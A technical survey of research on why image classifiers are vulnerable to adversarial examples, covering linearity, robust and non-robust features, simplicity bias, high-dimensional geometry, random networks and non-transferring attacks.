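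Melamed and colleagues also built an attack on this basis. An attacker who wants any wrong answer usually aims for the wrong classes in which the network already has most confidence. Melamed and colleagues instead divide the gap in scores between the correct class and each candidate by the length of the difference between their gradients. In a linear classifier, this gives the exact distance to the boundary with that class. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, their attack succeeded on every image that AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, could break, and on several more, with about a fifth of the computation. In one case, the right target ranked only 52nd in the network's order of confidence. The gradients at the original image are evidently useful for predicting which class an attack can reach. But the networks in this comparison had already been made robust, and Melamed and colleagues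 grant that ordinary classifiers are not entirely linear at the intermediate scale.

That restriction matters because robust networks tend to be more linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the same change of input crossed up to five times fewer regions in robustly trained networks. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports a similar contrast on 10,000 ImageNet images. Its measure takes two random perturbations of an image and compares the loss at a point between them with the weighted average of the losses at the two ends. The difference is zero for a linear function, and its average square was about a hundred times smaller in robustly trained models than in an ordinary one. Part of this may reflect a flatter loss rather than a more linear one, since making any function vary a tenth as much makes its squared differences a hundred times smaller.

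Other measurements also link greater nonlinearity to lower robustness. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), the number of linear regions around the data fell late in training, while robustness rose. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) found that the boundary between classes curves more sharply in more vulnerable networks. These are correlations, and Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether fewer regions make a network robust, robustness reduces the number of regions, or something else causes both.

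This is compatible with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, although it looks like the opposite of what that claim predicts. In the linear explanation, the damage is ε · m · n, so it depends on the average weight m as well as the number of pixels n. A function that is constant around an input is linear there, yet no small perturbation can change its output. A network is easy to fool when it has a steep slope in directions that people do not notice. According to the feature-based account, the slope is steep because those directions help to predict the label. The account does not need the slope to be constant, because it defines a robust feature by the worst allowed perturbation, whether or not a gradient step would find it.

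Local linearity can also produce adversarial examples in networks that have learned no features. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a single gradient step finds them in fully connected networks with random weights. According to *Feature Averaging* (2024), the main insight from such proofs is that random networks are approximately linear and that most inputs lie close to the decision boundary.

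## Can a task be linearly separable and still need a non-linear feature for robustness?

It can, and three coordinates are enough to show how. The following example is an illustration, not a published dataset. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the first coordinate is x₀ = 0.05y. The other two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, are each 1 or −1, and their product always equals y, as in exclusive-or. The data then consist of four equally likely points:

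| y | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −0.05 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −0.05 | −1 | 1 |

The flat boundary x₀ = 0 separates the classes. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can move x₀ from 0.05 to −0.05 or the reverse, and a classifier that relies on x₀ then gets every input wrong. The sign of x₁ · x₂ also gives the label, and an attacker with a budget below 1 cannot change that sign.

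No other linear classifier solves the problem. Such a classifier predicts the sign of w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Call y times this sum the margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct. Averaged over the four points, the terms in x₁ and x₂ cancel, because each coordinate matches the label on two points and contradicts it on the other two. The constant b cancels as well, which leaves 0.05w₀. At every point, the attacker can lower the margin by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, so the average margin after the attack is

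0.05w₀ − 0.1 · (|w₀| + |w₁| + |w₂|)

This is negative unless all the weights are zero, in which case the classifier gives the same answer everywhere. Either way it gets at least one of the four points wrong, so its robust accuracy is at most 75%. (The sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1 achieves this.)

The definitions of Ilyas and colleagues fit this example well, since x₀ is a non-robust feature at this budget and the product is a robust one. But with the two Gaussian clouds, a learner could gain robustness by reweighting the existing coordinates. Here the learner has to compute a new quantity, such as the product, because no choice of weights on the original coordinates gives robustness.

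### Robust rules that no linear classifier can match

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, give a more general construction. An input has one real-valued coordinate and p random bits. Only k of the bits matter, through their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The label, here 0 or 1, is set by a separate coin flip. The real-valued coordinate always lies on the label's side of a threshold ρ. Its distance from ρ is at most ε if the parity equals the label, and between 2ε and 3ε otherwise.

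Thresholding the real-valued coordinate at ρ labels every input correctly, but an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can push half of all inputs across the threshold. The robust classifier uses the threshold only for inputs far from ρ. For inputs close to ρ, it rounds the bits to undo any shift smaller than 0.5, then uses their parity. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can learn this rule from data, that no linear classifier is robust, and that any polynomial expressing the rule has degree at least k.

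Their proof of robustness does not cover the full theorem. If an input lies at ρ + 2ε and the attacker lowers it by ε, it lands where the classifier relies on the parity, which is wrong for this input. For such inputs, the proof covers shifts only up to ε/2. The main conclusion still holds at this smaller budget if k is at least 2, because the averaging argument above then applies to the inputs within ε/2 of the threshold.

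The construction also raises a difficulty for the definitions. The parity is independent of the label, so on its own it has zero correlation with the label and does not count as a useful feature. But a robust classifier needs it, because it is informative for inputs near the threshold.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, used a simpler non-linear step, rounding. Each of n coordinates equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. With n = 40,000, the sum of the coordinates is on average 800 on the label's side of zero, with a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign gives the wrong label only about three times in 100,000. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000. Random noise of the same size per coordinate adds a standard deviation of only about 58, so it does almost no harm. Rounding every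 coordinate back to 1 or −1 before adding removes the attack completely, but Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier stays vulnerable.

Unlike in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the conflict between accuracy and robustness here affects only linear classifiers, because a non-linear classifier can still recognise a 1 that the attacker has moved to 0.5. Nakkiran proves that for linear classifiers with weights of 0 or 1, robust accuracy falls towards zero as ordinary accuracy approaches 100%. He suggests that the trade-off seen in practice may also come from the kinds of classifier people train rather than from the data.

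Rounding is a simple fix, but Nakkiran's other construction shows that a robust classifier can be far more complicated than an ordinary one. The label is y = g(z), where z is a string of n random bits and g is some function of them. One extra coordinate contains ε · g(z), so a classifier can solve the task by reading that coordinate. An attacker who can erase it leaves only z, and a robust classifier then has to compute g itself. If g is a random function, this takes time exponential in n. Nakkiran concedes that nature is unlikely to produce such a function, but points out that a g too hard for networks of a given size would have the same effect on those networks. The three-coordinate example is a mild case in which g only multiplies two signs.

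A non-linear step can also reduce the data needed to find a robust classifier, even when a robust linear one exists. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied inputs whose d coordinates are each 1 or −1. The two classes have fixed, opposite patterns of signs, and each coordinate matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ.

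Suppose d is 10,000 and τ is 0.1, and a learner uses a single labelled example as its weights. These weights match the true pattern in about 60% of the coordinates. On new inputs, the score in favour of the correct class averages about 400 with a standard deviation of about 100, so the classifier is almost always right. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets an attacker shift the score by 1,000, enough to reverse it. With the true pattern as weights, the score would average 2,000 and stay positive under the same attack. The linear learner therefore fails for lack of data. If the classifier first replaces each coordinate with its sign (1 or −1), the attack has no effect and one example is enough.

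Schmidt and colleagues prove this in general. For budgets below 3τ, linear learners need a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²d, while a classifier with thresholding needs only one example for any budget below 1. For two spherical Gaussian clouds, however, they prove that robustness takes up to about √d times as much data with any learning algorithm, and that a linear classifier does as well as any other. On MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, adding a thresholding layer to an ordinary network gave almost the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1. Pixels in colour photographs do not fall into two such groups.

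### Training prefers the simple feature

These constructions show that a robust non-linear rule can exist, but not that training finds it. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) tested whether training does so on a two-class toy problem. Three ReLU networks, with two or four layers and up to 1,000 units per layer, learned decision boundaries much simpler than robustness required. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, was far more robust on the same data.

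Shah, Tamuly and colleagues made the comparison precise in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) by building datasets from features of known complexity. They measure a feature's complexity by the number of linear pieces a classifier needs to predict the label from that feature alone. For a linear feature, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so one piece is enough. For a five-slab feature, the classes alternate across five separate bands of values, so the classifier needs four pieces.

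Shah and colleagues' main dataset has 50 dimensions, with one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which predicts the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test inputs, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature lowered the networks' accuracy to chance. When all 49 slab features were shuffled at once, the networks' scores still separated the classes perfectly. This happened with fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and a wide network used none of the complex features even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained without the linear feature learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so difficulty alone does not explain why the other networks didn't use them.

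The networks use the simplest feature available, which need not be linear. When the data contained one five-slab feature and many seven-slab ones, the networks used only the five-slab feature. They also use the simplest feature when more complex ones are more accurate. In another dataset, noise limited the linear feature to 95% accuracy while each seven-slab feature still gave 100%, and fully connected networks stayed at about 95%.

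Shah and colleagues also prove a theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and many noise coordinates. After a fixed number of gradient steps, the network is almost perfectly accurate, and its weights on the linear coordinate are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab coordinate. This holds even if the gap between the classes is much narrower along the linear coordinate.

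In the 50-dimensional dataset, an ℓ2 attacker must spread the perturbation over many features to fool a classifier that averages the evidence from all of them, so the perturbation size needed grows as √d. A network that uses one feature can be fooled by a perturbation of fixed size, however many other features are available. When Shah and colleagues computed single perturbations that work on many inputs, 99.6% of the perturbation fell on the linear feature. The slab features have narrow gaps too, so the linear feature is no more fragile than any one of them, and the network is vulnerable because it uses so little of the available evidence.

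To test image classifiers, Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or a truck, so that either half was enough to determine the label. GoogLeNet can tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone, but on the stacked images, it and three other image architectures used only the digit. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that evidence of this kind comes from partly artificial datasets because the field lacks a general and rigorous definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues present the extension to natural data as a conjecture.

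Adversarial training did not remove the bias in these experiments. It made fully connected networks combine several simple features, which made them somewhat more robust, but they still used none of the complex ones. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues got a different result with natural photographs. They added a faint pattern to each CIFAR-10 image, one pattern per class, so that a linear classifier could tell the patterns apart. At a strength of 8 brightness steps out of 255, ordinary training gave almost perfect accuracy on these images but only chance accuracy on images without the pattern, so the network had not used the photographs. Adversarial training with multi-step PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 6 brightness steps produced a network that used both the pattern and the photograph.

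When training used a weaker attack, with a single gradient step instead of PGD, the network used both sources of evidence for about eight epochs (passes through the training set). Then it stopped using the photographs and its robust accuracy fell to zero, which is known as catastrophic overfitting. This collapse does not occur on unaltered CIFAR-10 at the same budget, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues interpret it as a way for the network to avoid learning complex robust features. Together with the results of Shah and colleagues, this suggests that adversarial training can lead a network to learn complex robust features but does not guarantee it.

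### Averaging clusters instead of detecting them

Training can also produce a fragile classifier when all the relevant directions are equally simple. The data in *Feature Averaging* form k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres are perpendicular vectors of length √d, and the points scatter around them with a standard deviation of 1 per coordinate. A two-layer ReLU network with a fixed output layer learns to separate the classes.

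A robust network would have a separate unit for each cluster, active only for inputs near that cluster's centre. The paper proves that gradient descent instead makes every unit for a class point towards the average of that class's centres, so the whole network amounts to a linear classifier. This network is almost perfectly accurate, but an ℓ2 attack of size proportional to √(d/k) makes it misclassify almost every input, while the robust network withstands attacks of size proportional to √d. The proof confirms, in this setting, an earlier conjecture by Hancheng Min and René Vidal.

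An example with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, as in the paper's simulation, shows where the difference comes from. Ignoring the scatter, an input contains one centre at full strength and none of the others. The attacker subtracts a tenth of each of the five centres in the correct class and adds a tenth of each of the five in the wrong class. The total for the correct class falls from 1 to 0.5, and the total for the wrong class rises from 0 to 0.5, which puts the input on the boundary. This perturbation has a length of 17.5, while the point halfway to another cluster's centre is 39.2 away. If each unit responded only when its centre was above half strength, the perturbation would not change which units respond, because the original centre is still present at 0.9 and the others at no more than 0.1.

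In Ilyas and colleagues' terms, the same direction can give a robust or a non-robust feature, depending on whether the classifier applies a threshold to the projection. The projection of an input onto one centre has a correlation of about 0.33 with the label or its opposite. An attacker with a budget of 17.5 can reverse this to about −0.72. If the projection first passes through a threshold at half strength, the correlation stays at 0.33 under the same attack.

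The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that the centres are exactly perpendicular, the initial weights are small, and the number of dimensions grows at least as fast as k¹⁰. The simulation has far fewer dimensions than a literal reading of that exponent requires, but it shows the same averaging.

*Feature Averaging* also proposes a remedy. If the training labels identify each example's cluster and not just its class, gradient descent provably learns the individual cluster centres, and the network becomes as robust as the data allow, up to a constant factor. This robustness depends on which solution gradient descent finds as well as on the finer labels, because other networks classify all the clusters correctly and are still fragile.

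The researchers merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five. They trained one ResNet-18 on the two group labels and another on the original ten, then used both to predict the group. The network trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy as the perturbation budget grew. The same was true of a network trained on ten digits when the task was to separate odd from even. They also retrained the last layers of a ResNet-18. With two labels, the weights pointed about equally towards the average activations of all five classes in a group, but with ten labels they pointed mainly towards a single class.

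*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) found the opposite effect under adversarial training. Robust accuracy on a two-class task fell as the number of output classes increased, while ordinary training on finer labels slightly improved ordinary accuracy. This result is compatible with *Feature Averaging*, where the gains come from ordinary training, but it casts doubt on finer labels as a general defence.

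### Strong, rare features and weak, common ones

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, by Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li, gives a related theory of why a network might learn non-robust features when robust ones are just as easy to express. In its patch-based data, robust features, like the ears of a cat, are strong but occur in few patches, while non-robust features are weak but occur in almost all the other patches. All the features are perpendicular directions, so neither kind is more complex.

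In the paper's simulation, an input has 16 patches. One contains the robust feature at strength 2, and the other 15 contain the non-robust feature at strength 1. The ℓ∞ budget is 1.2, enough to erase the non-robust feature but not the robust one. The model is a small two-layer convolutional network whose units respond to a weak signal in proportion to its cube. Early in training, the weight on a feature therefore grows in proportion to the sum of its cubed strengths across the patches, which is 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one. Growth also accelerates as a weight gets larger, so the non-robust feature pulls ahead. Once the network fits its training data, the gradient almost vanishes and the robust feature remains largely unlearned.

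Li and Li prove that ordinary training produces a network with nearly perfect accuracy on unmodified inputs and almost zero accuracy under attack. The attack in the proof replaces the weak features with those of another class. It does not depend on the particular network, which would help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

Adversarial training begins the same way. But once the network relies on the weak features, the attack removes them and their weights stop growing. The strong features partly survive the attack, so the network keeps learning them. In the simulation, this change came at about epoch 150, and robust accuracy was zero until then.

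According to the theorem, the resulting network also resists every perturbation within the budget, but this claim appears too strong for this data model. An attacker could add another class's robust feature to all 16 patches at strength 1.2, for a total of 19.2, while the correct class has at most 2. The same problem arises under the theorem's general assumptions, because the budget is about as large as the weak features, which together outweigh the strong ones. Units that ignored every signal below a suitable threshold could block such an attack when the robust features are much stronger than the budget, but this network's units have no such threshold. This problem does not affect the account of which features the network learns, because the training attack only lowers the correct class's score.

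To check the theory on real images, Li and Li rebuilt MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) by matching the activations of ordinary and adversarially trained networks, much as Ilyas and colleagues did. Ordinary training raised accuracy mainly on the non-robust versions. Adversarial training raised accuracy on the robust versions and limited it on the non-robust ones. These results fit the theory, but the method works only if activation matching separates the two kinds of feature. The experiment also does not test whether the non-robust features of photographs are weaker and more common than the robust ones.

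### A non-linear label that needs no extra features

A label can depend non-linearly on the input without robustness requiring any new features. In a multi-index model, the output is a possibly highly non-linear function of the input's projections onto a few hidden directions. Exclusive-or is a simple example when the input has many coordinates but the label depends only on x₁ and x₂.

Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2024), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, prove that the hidden directions are also the best low-dimensional summary of the input for a model that must withstand ℓ2 attacks. A network can therefore learn its features by ordinary training, and then only its linear readout needs adversarial training. The number of additional examples this takes does not depend on the input dimension.

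The theorem of Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues measures errors by squared loss and assumes that the coordinates along the hidden directions are statistically independent of all the others. The other coordinates then carry no information about the label, so a robust model gains nothing from them. The three-coordinate example violates this assumption. The sign of x₀ gives the label, so x₀ can be treated as the hidden direction, but x₁ · x₂ contains the same information in a more robust form. The need for a new feature thus comes from a second, more robust source of the same information, and a non-linear label is neither necessary nor sufficient for that need.

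### Complexity as a separate property of features

These results give a reason to record both how hard a feature is to compute and how well it withstands an attack, because the two properties are independent in principle. In Nakkiran's second construction, the fragile feature is trivial to compute and the robust one is very hard, whereas in Li and Li's model both are simple directions. None of these studies measures how complex the robust features of ordinary photographs are, so it remains open how often robust features are also hard to compute outside constructed data.

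The account does need one change, because a feature's usefulness alone does not determine whether a network will learn it. In the formal model of Ilyas and colleagues, training gives weight to any feature that correlates with the label, but the networks of Shah and colleagues gave no weight to dozens of perfectly predictive features. A useful robust feature may therefore remain unused even after adversarial training. This also affects how to interpret the robustified dataset, whose images preserve what one adversarially trained network responded to. If photographs contain robust features too complex for that network, the dataset lacks them, and its results may underestimate what robust features can do.

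The theorems about training still assume data that are easy to separate in input space. In Shah and colleagues' theorem, a single coordinate divides the classes exactly. *Feature Averaging* assumes well-separated clusters, and Li and Li give every class its own perpendicular directions, so in both models a linear classifier is almost perfectly accurate on unmodified inputs. The proofs explain why gradient descent reaches a fragile solution when an easy one is available, but they do not cover tasks such as distinguishing two concentric spheres, where even ordinary accuracy requires a curved boundary.

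## Can adversarial examples arise without non-robust features?

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, looked for adversarial examples in a task with a curved boundary and one obvious robust feature. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the label is the sphere it lies on. No flat boundary separates the classes, because the outer sphere surrounds the inner one. No linear function of the coordinates is even a useful feature, because opposite points on a sphere have the same label and the function's values at those points cancel.

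A point's distance from the centre determines its class. Shifted and scaled, this feature is (‖x‖ − 1.15)/0.15, which is −1 on the inner sphere and 1 on the outer, so its usefulness is 1. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can change the distance by at most ε, which reduces the feature's usefulness to 1 − ε/0.15. The feature is therefore robust for every budget below 0.15, the distance from either sphere to the midpoint between them.

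Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points. It classified 20 million new points without error. They attacked it with a version of PGD that returns the point to its own sphere after every step, which keeps its distance from the centre, and therefore its correct label, unchanged. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. However, 0.18 is small only relative to distances along the sphere, since a step of 0.15 straight outwards would reach the midpoint between the spheres. In fewer than 100 dimensions the attack found no errors, though it may have missed some.

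### Rare errors close to most points

In high dimensions, errors can be rare and still lie near almost every point. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, any single coordinate of a random point is usually near zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045. Suppose a model errs only inside a cap around one pole, and the cap covers 1% of the sphere. The edge of the cap is then 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, at a height of only 0.10. Most points are near the equator, so they are about 0.10 away from an error.

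A cap is the most favourable arrangement. By a known theorem of geometry, any other set of errors that covers the same share of the sphere lies at least as close on average. For a model with accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in 10 million raises this limit only from 0.10 to 0.23. The limit holds for every model, linear or not. Gilmer and colleagues compared it with the average distance for 60 trained networks of three architectures, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. The two were close wherever the error rate was high enough to measure.

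The theorem takes the errors as given. To find out why any remain, Gilmer and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer whose units square their input. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, its boundary is the ellipsoid

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

The network classifies every point correctly if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. With an unlimited supply of new points, training found such a solution. With one million training points, the trained network made no errors on 20 million random test points, although most of its 500 coefficients were outside that range (the paper gives both 325 and 394). A typical point spreads its squared length evenly over all the axes, so its classification depends almost entirely on the average coefficient. An attacker can cause an error by shifting the point towards the axes with the worst coefficients.

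Even when training began with every coefficient in the correct range, the network had adversarial examples again after 1,000 steps. The average loss kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, nearly all of which comes from typical points.

Whether the spheres lack non-robust features depends on how one reads the definition. The square of a single coordinate tends to be slightly larger on the outer sphere, so it has a correlation of about 0.17 with the label. Moving a point by 0.18 along the inner sphere can make a typical squared coordinate 25 times larger, far above the average for the outer sphere, so each squared coordinate is a useful non-robust feature. But the equally weighted sum of all 500 squares is the squared distance from the centre, which is robust. The perfect and the flawed quadratic networks use the same features, so the flaw comes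 from the weights, and more data removes it.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a modest number of examples is enough to build a nearly perfect classifier for the spheres, on both attacked and unmodified inputs. Its method links any two points closer together than a threshold slightly above √2. Random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart and those on the outer sphere about 1.84, so the inner points form one tight cluster and the outer points stay isolated. Vulnerability in this task therefore depends on the learning method as well as on the geometry.

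Natural data is much less evenly spread than a sphere. In MNIST, most of the variation lies along about 100 of the 784 directions. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the test images and whose average ℓ2 distance from the test images was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 1.4% of the images and had errors at a distance of about 5.0, though this may be an overestimate because attacks can miss the nearest error. A network with a low error rate on MNIST can therefore be far more robust than ordinary training makes it, and geometry alone does not explain why the ordinary network's errors are so close. Non-robust features are one possible explanation, since a network that relies on them will have errors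 in the directions where a small step reverses those features.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) similarly proves that when a class takes up a large enough part of a high-dimensional sphere, nearly every point in it lies close to the class boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. Daniely and Schacham (2020) object in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* that such results describe tasks in which every classifier is vulnerable. Adversarial examples are puzzling because people classify the altered images correctly, so the more interesting tasks are those for which a robust classifier exists.

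### Networks with random weights

Daniely and Schacham studied untrained ReLU networks with random Gaussian weights, where each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any distribution of inputs, most such networks change their answer on most inputs x under some perturbation of length about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of input coordinates. Gradient descent with small enough steps finds such a perturbation.

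The simplest example is a random linear function w · x, in which each weight has variance 1/d. For d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and an input of length √d, or about 55, the output has a standard deviation of 1. The gradient is w itself, which has a length of about 1. Moving the input a distance of |w · x|/‖w‖ along w, in the direction that brings the output toward zero, reaches the decision boundary. This distance is usually about 1 or less, under 2% of the input's length. Such a small step is enough because its contributions to the output all add up, while the input's have random signs and mostly cancel.

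Non-linear random networks behave similarly because they are almost linear over the length of an adversarial perturbation. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) scale the weights so that the output and the length of its gradient are both of order 1. For smooth activation functions, a step of length 1 changes the gradient by only about 1/√d, again up to logarithmic factors. The gradient therefore stays nearly constant along the step, and a single gradient step is enough to change the sign of the output. For wide ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues also point out that the gradient could be replaced by one fixed direction that works for every input. They regard their theorems as confirming the linear explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues.

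Later theorems cover more architectures. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) allows any constant number of layers and a wide range of widths. It also proves that if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of the input dimension, a random network can compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves that adversarial examples also exist in random convolutional networks with smooth activation functions, where a single gradient step again finds one at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d. This distance is essentially the smallest possible, because a random linear function needs perturbations of at least this order.

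A random network isn't accurate to begin with, so the theorems concern changes in its predicted class rather than errors. They show that a network can be highly sensitive without having learned any predictive pattern, but they don't show that trained networks are vulnerable for the same reason. Training pushes the outputs for the two classes apart, which can increase the distance from inputs to the decision boundary, and it also changes the gradients. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks remain nearly linear after training, as they are at random initialisation.

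Daniely and Schacham also ran a small experiment on trained networks. The networks had two to eight layers and learned to distinguish even from odd MNIST digits, with each image x scaled so that ‖x‖/√d equals 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. This distance is of the order the theorem gives for random networks, but the trained networks had also learned features of digits, so the experiment cannot show whether the adversarial examples arose from those features or for the same reason as in random networks.

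Transfer is harder to explain with random weights. Two independently drawn weight vectors in 3,072 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a step of length 1 along one changes the other function's output by only about 0.018. Leftover randomness alone would therefore not explain why ordinary attacks transfer between trained networks.

### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, set out to construct adversarial examples that fool only one network. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network f to attack, and ten more copies f₁ to f₁₀ from different random starting weights. His attack lowers the attacked network's loss for a target class c while also lowering the other networks' loss for the true class y:

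x(t+1) = Π( x(t) − α · ( ∇L(f, x(t), c) + average over i of ∇L(fᵢ, x(t), y) ) )

The result should fool f but none of the ten copies. Nakkiran tested whether it also failed to fool a newly trained network, and whether a network could learn the task from such examples. For the second test, he repeated the fixed-rule experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which each image is labeled with the class that follows its original class on the list.

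| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on the examples, true labels | Same, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

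Nearly every image has an adversarial example of this kind at the same perturbation budget, but almost none of these examples fool another network. A network trained on them mostly learns the association a person would see, such as pictures of dogs being labeled "frog", and predicts the true labels less accurately than random guessing.

The fixed rule makes this second result hard to interpret. In these training sets the visible animal always predicts the shifted label, so a network might ignore a faint pattern of the target class even if the perturbations contained one. The attack also rewards any change that makes the ten copies more likely to assign the image to its original class. Random targets avoid much of this difficulty because the original class no longer predicts the assigned label. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated Nakkiran's construction with random targets,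 and the new network scored 11.3% on the true labels, compared with 62.0% for ordinary PGD and 10% expected from guessing. The non-transferring perturbations evidently contain almost nothing that helps to recognise the target class.

Nakkiran also built a dataset that, in his view, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Each image is all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is 1, a linear classifier can identify the colour even under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. An attack with a budget of only 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. To fit the wrong labels, the network has to make different predictions for nearly identical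 images, so its output changes sharply with small changes in the input.

Nakkiran writes "any reasonable definition" because he considers the definition of Ilyas and colleagues vacuous, since every data distribution has non-robust features under it. Given any robust feature, one can define another that has the same values on the data but the opposite values at nearby points where there are no data. If a trained classifier is accurate but an attack can reverse most of its answers, its output is itself a useful non-robust feature, so every adversarial bug becomes an attack on a non-robust feature by definition. The account is testable only if a non-robust feature is a pattern in the data that other networks can also learn, which is the sense used in the mislabelled-dataset experiments.

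Engstrom and colleagues agree that such bugs exist but argue that useful non-robust features would still make a bug-free network vulnerable. They add that Nakkiran's examples strengthen the evidence for a link between features and transfer, since removing transfer also removed what a new network could learn from them. His dataset falls on the trend line of their earlier comparison between learning and transfer.

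Another part of the reply is less well supported. Nakkiran had suggested that PGD might add traces of the target class only incidentally, as when turning a dog into a plane makes the picture bluer. Engstrom and colleagues answer that a network trained on such weak traces would rely mainly on the visible animal, whereas theirs relied more on the invisible patterns. Nakkiran's own PGD results support this for the ℓ2 attack but not for the ℓ∞ attack, where the network's predictions matched the shifted labels more often than the true ones. Even standard attacks therefore differ in how strongly their perturbations carry features of the target class.

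### Measuring the mixture

Nakkiran showed that both kinds of adversarial example exist, but not how often an ordinary attack produces each. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, from January 2026, proposes a measure based on retraining. Its authors trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged the class probabilities that the copies assign to an image. For an original image and its adversarial version, the score is

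score = JS(original, adversarial) / average JS between unmodified images of the two classes

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it compares averaged class probabilities. The two classes in the denominator are the original class and the one into which the attack moved the image. A score near 1 means that the attack changes the copies' predictions as much as replacing the image with a real one of the other class would. A score near 0 means that the copies' predictions barely change, and the paper then attributes the attack's success to a bug in one network.

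The measure assumes that networks retrained in the same way learn the same predictive patterns, so any differences between them are accidents of individual training runs. The paper cites evidence that convolutional networks with different starting weights learn very similar boundaries, but warns that the assumption may fail where results vary widely between runs. The measure would count a flaw shared by all copies of an architecture as a feature, and a real pattern learned by only one copy as a bug. The score could also miss features that an attack changes only partly, because if the copies are very confident, a perturbation can considerably reduce their evidence for the original class before the probabilities change.

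A separate test supports the distinction. The researchers made adversarial examples with ordinary PGD and with Nakkiran's attack, using an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, and then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in the network's training. The network still assigned the target label to about 95% of the ordinary examples, but to only 3.9% of the non-transferring examples from Nakkiran's attack. It gave 85.7% of the non-transferring examples the label of the original image. Real patterns in the data should survive such changes, since training on altered copies favours patterns that do.

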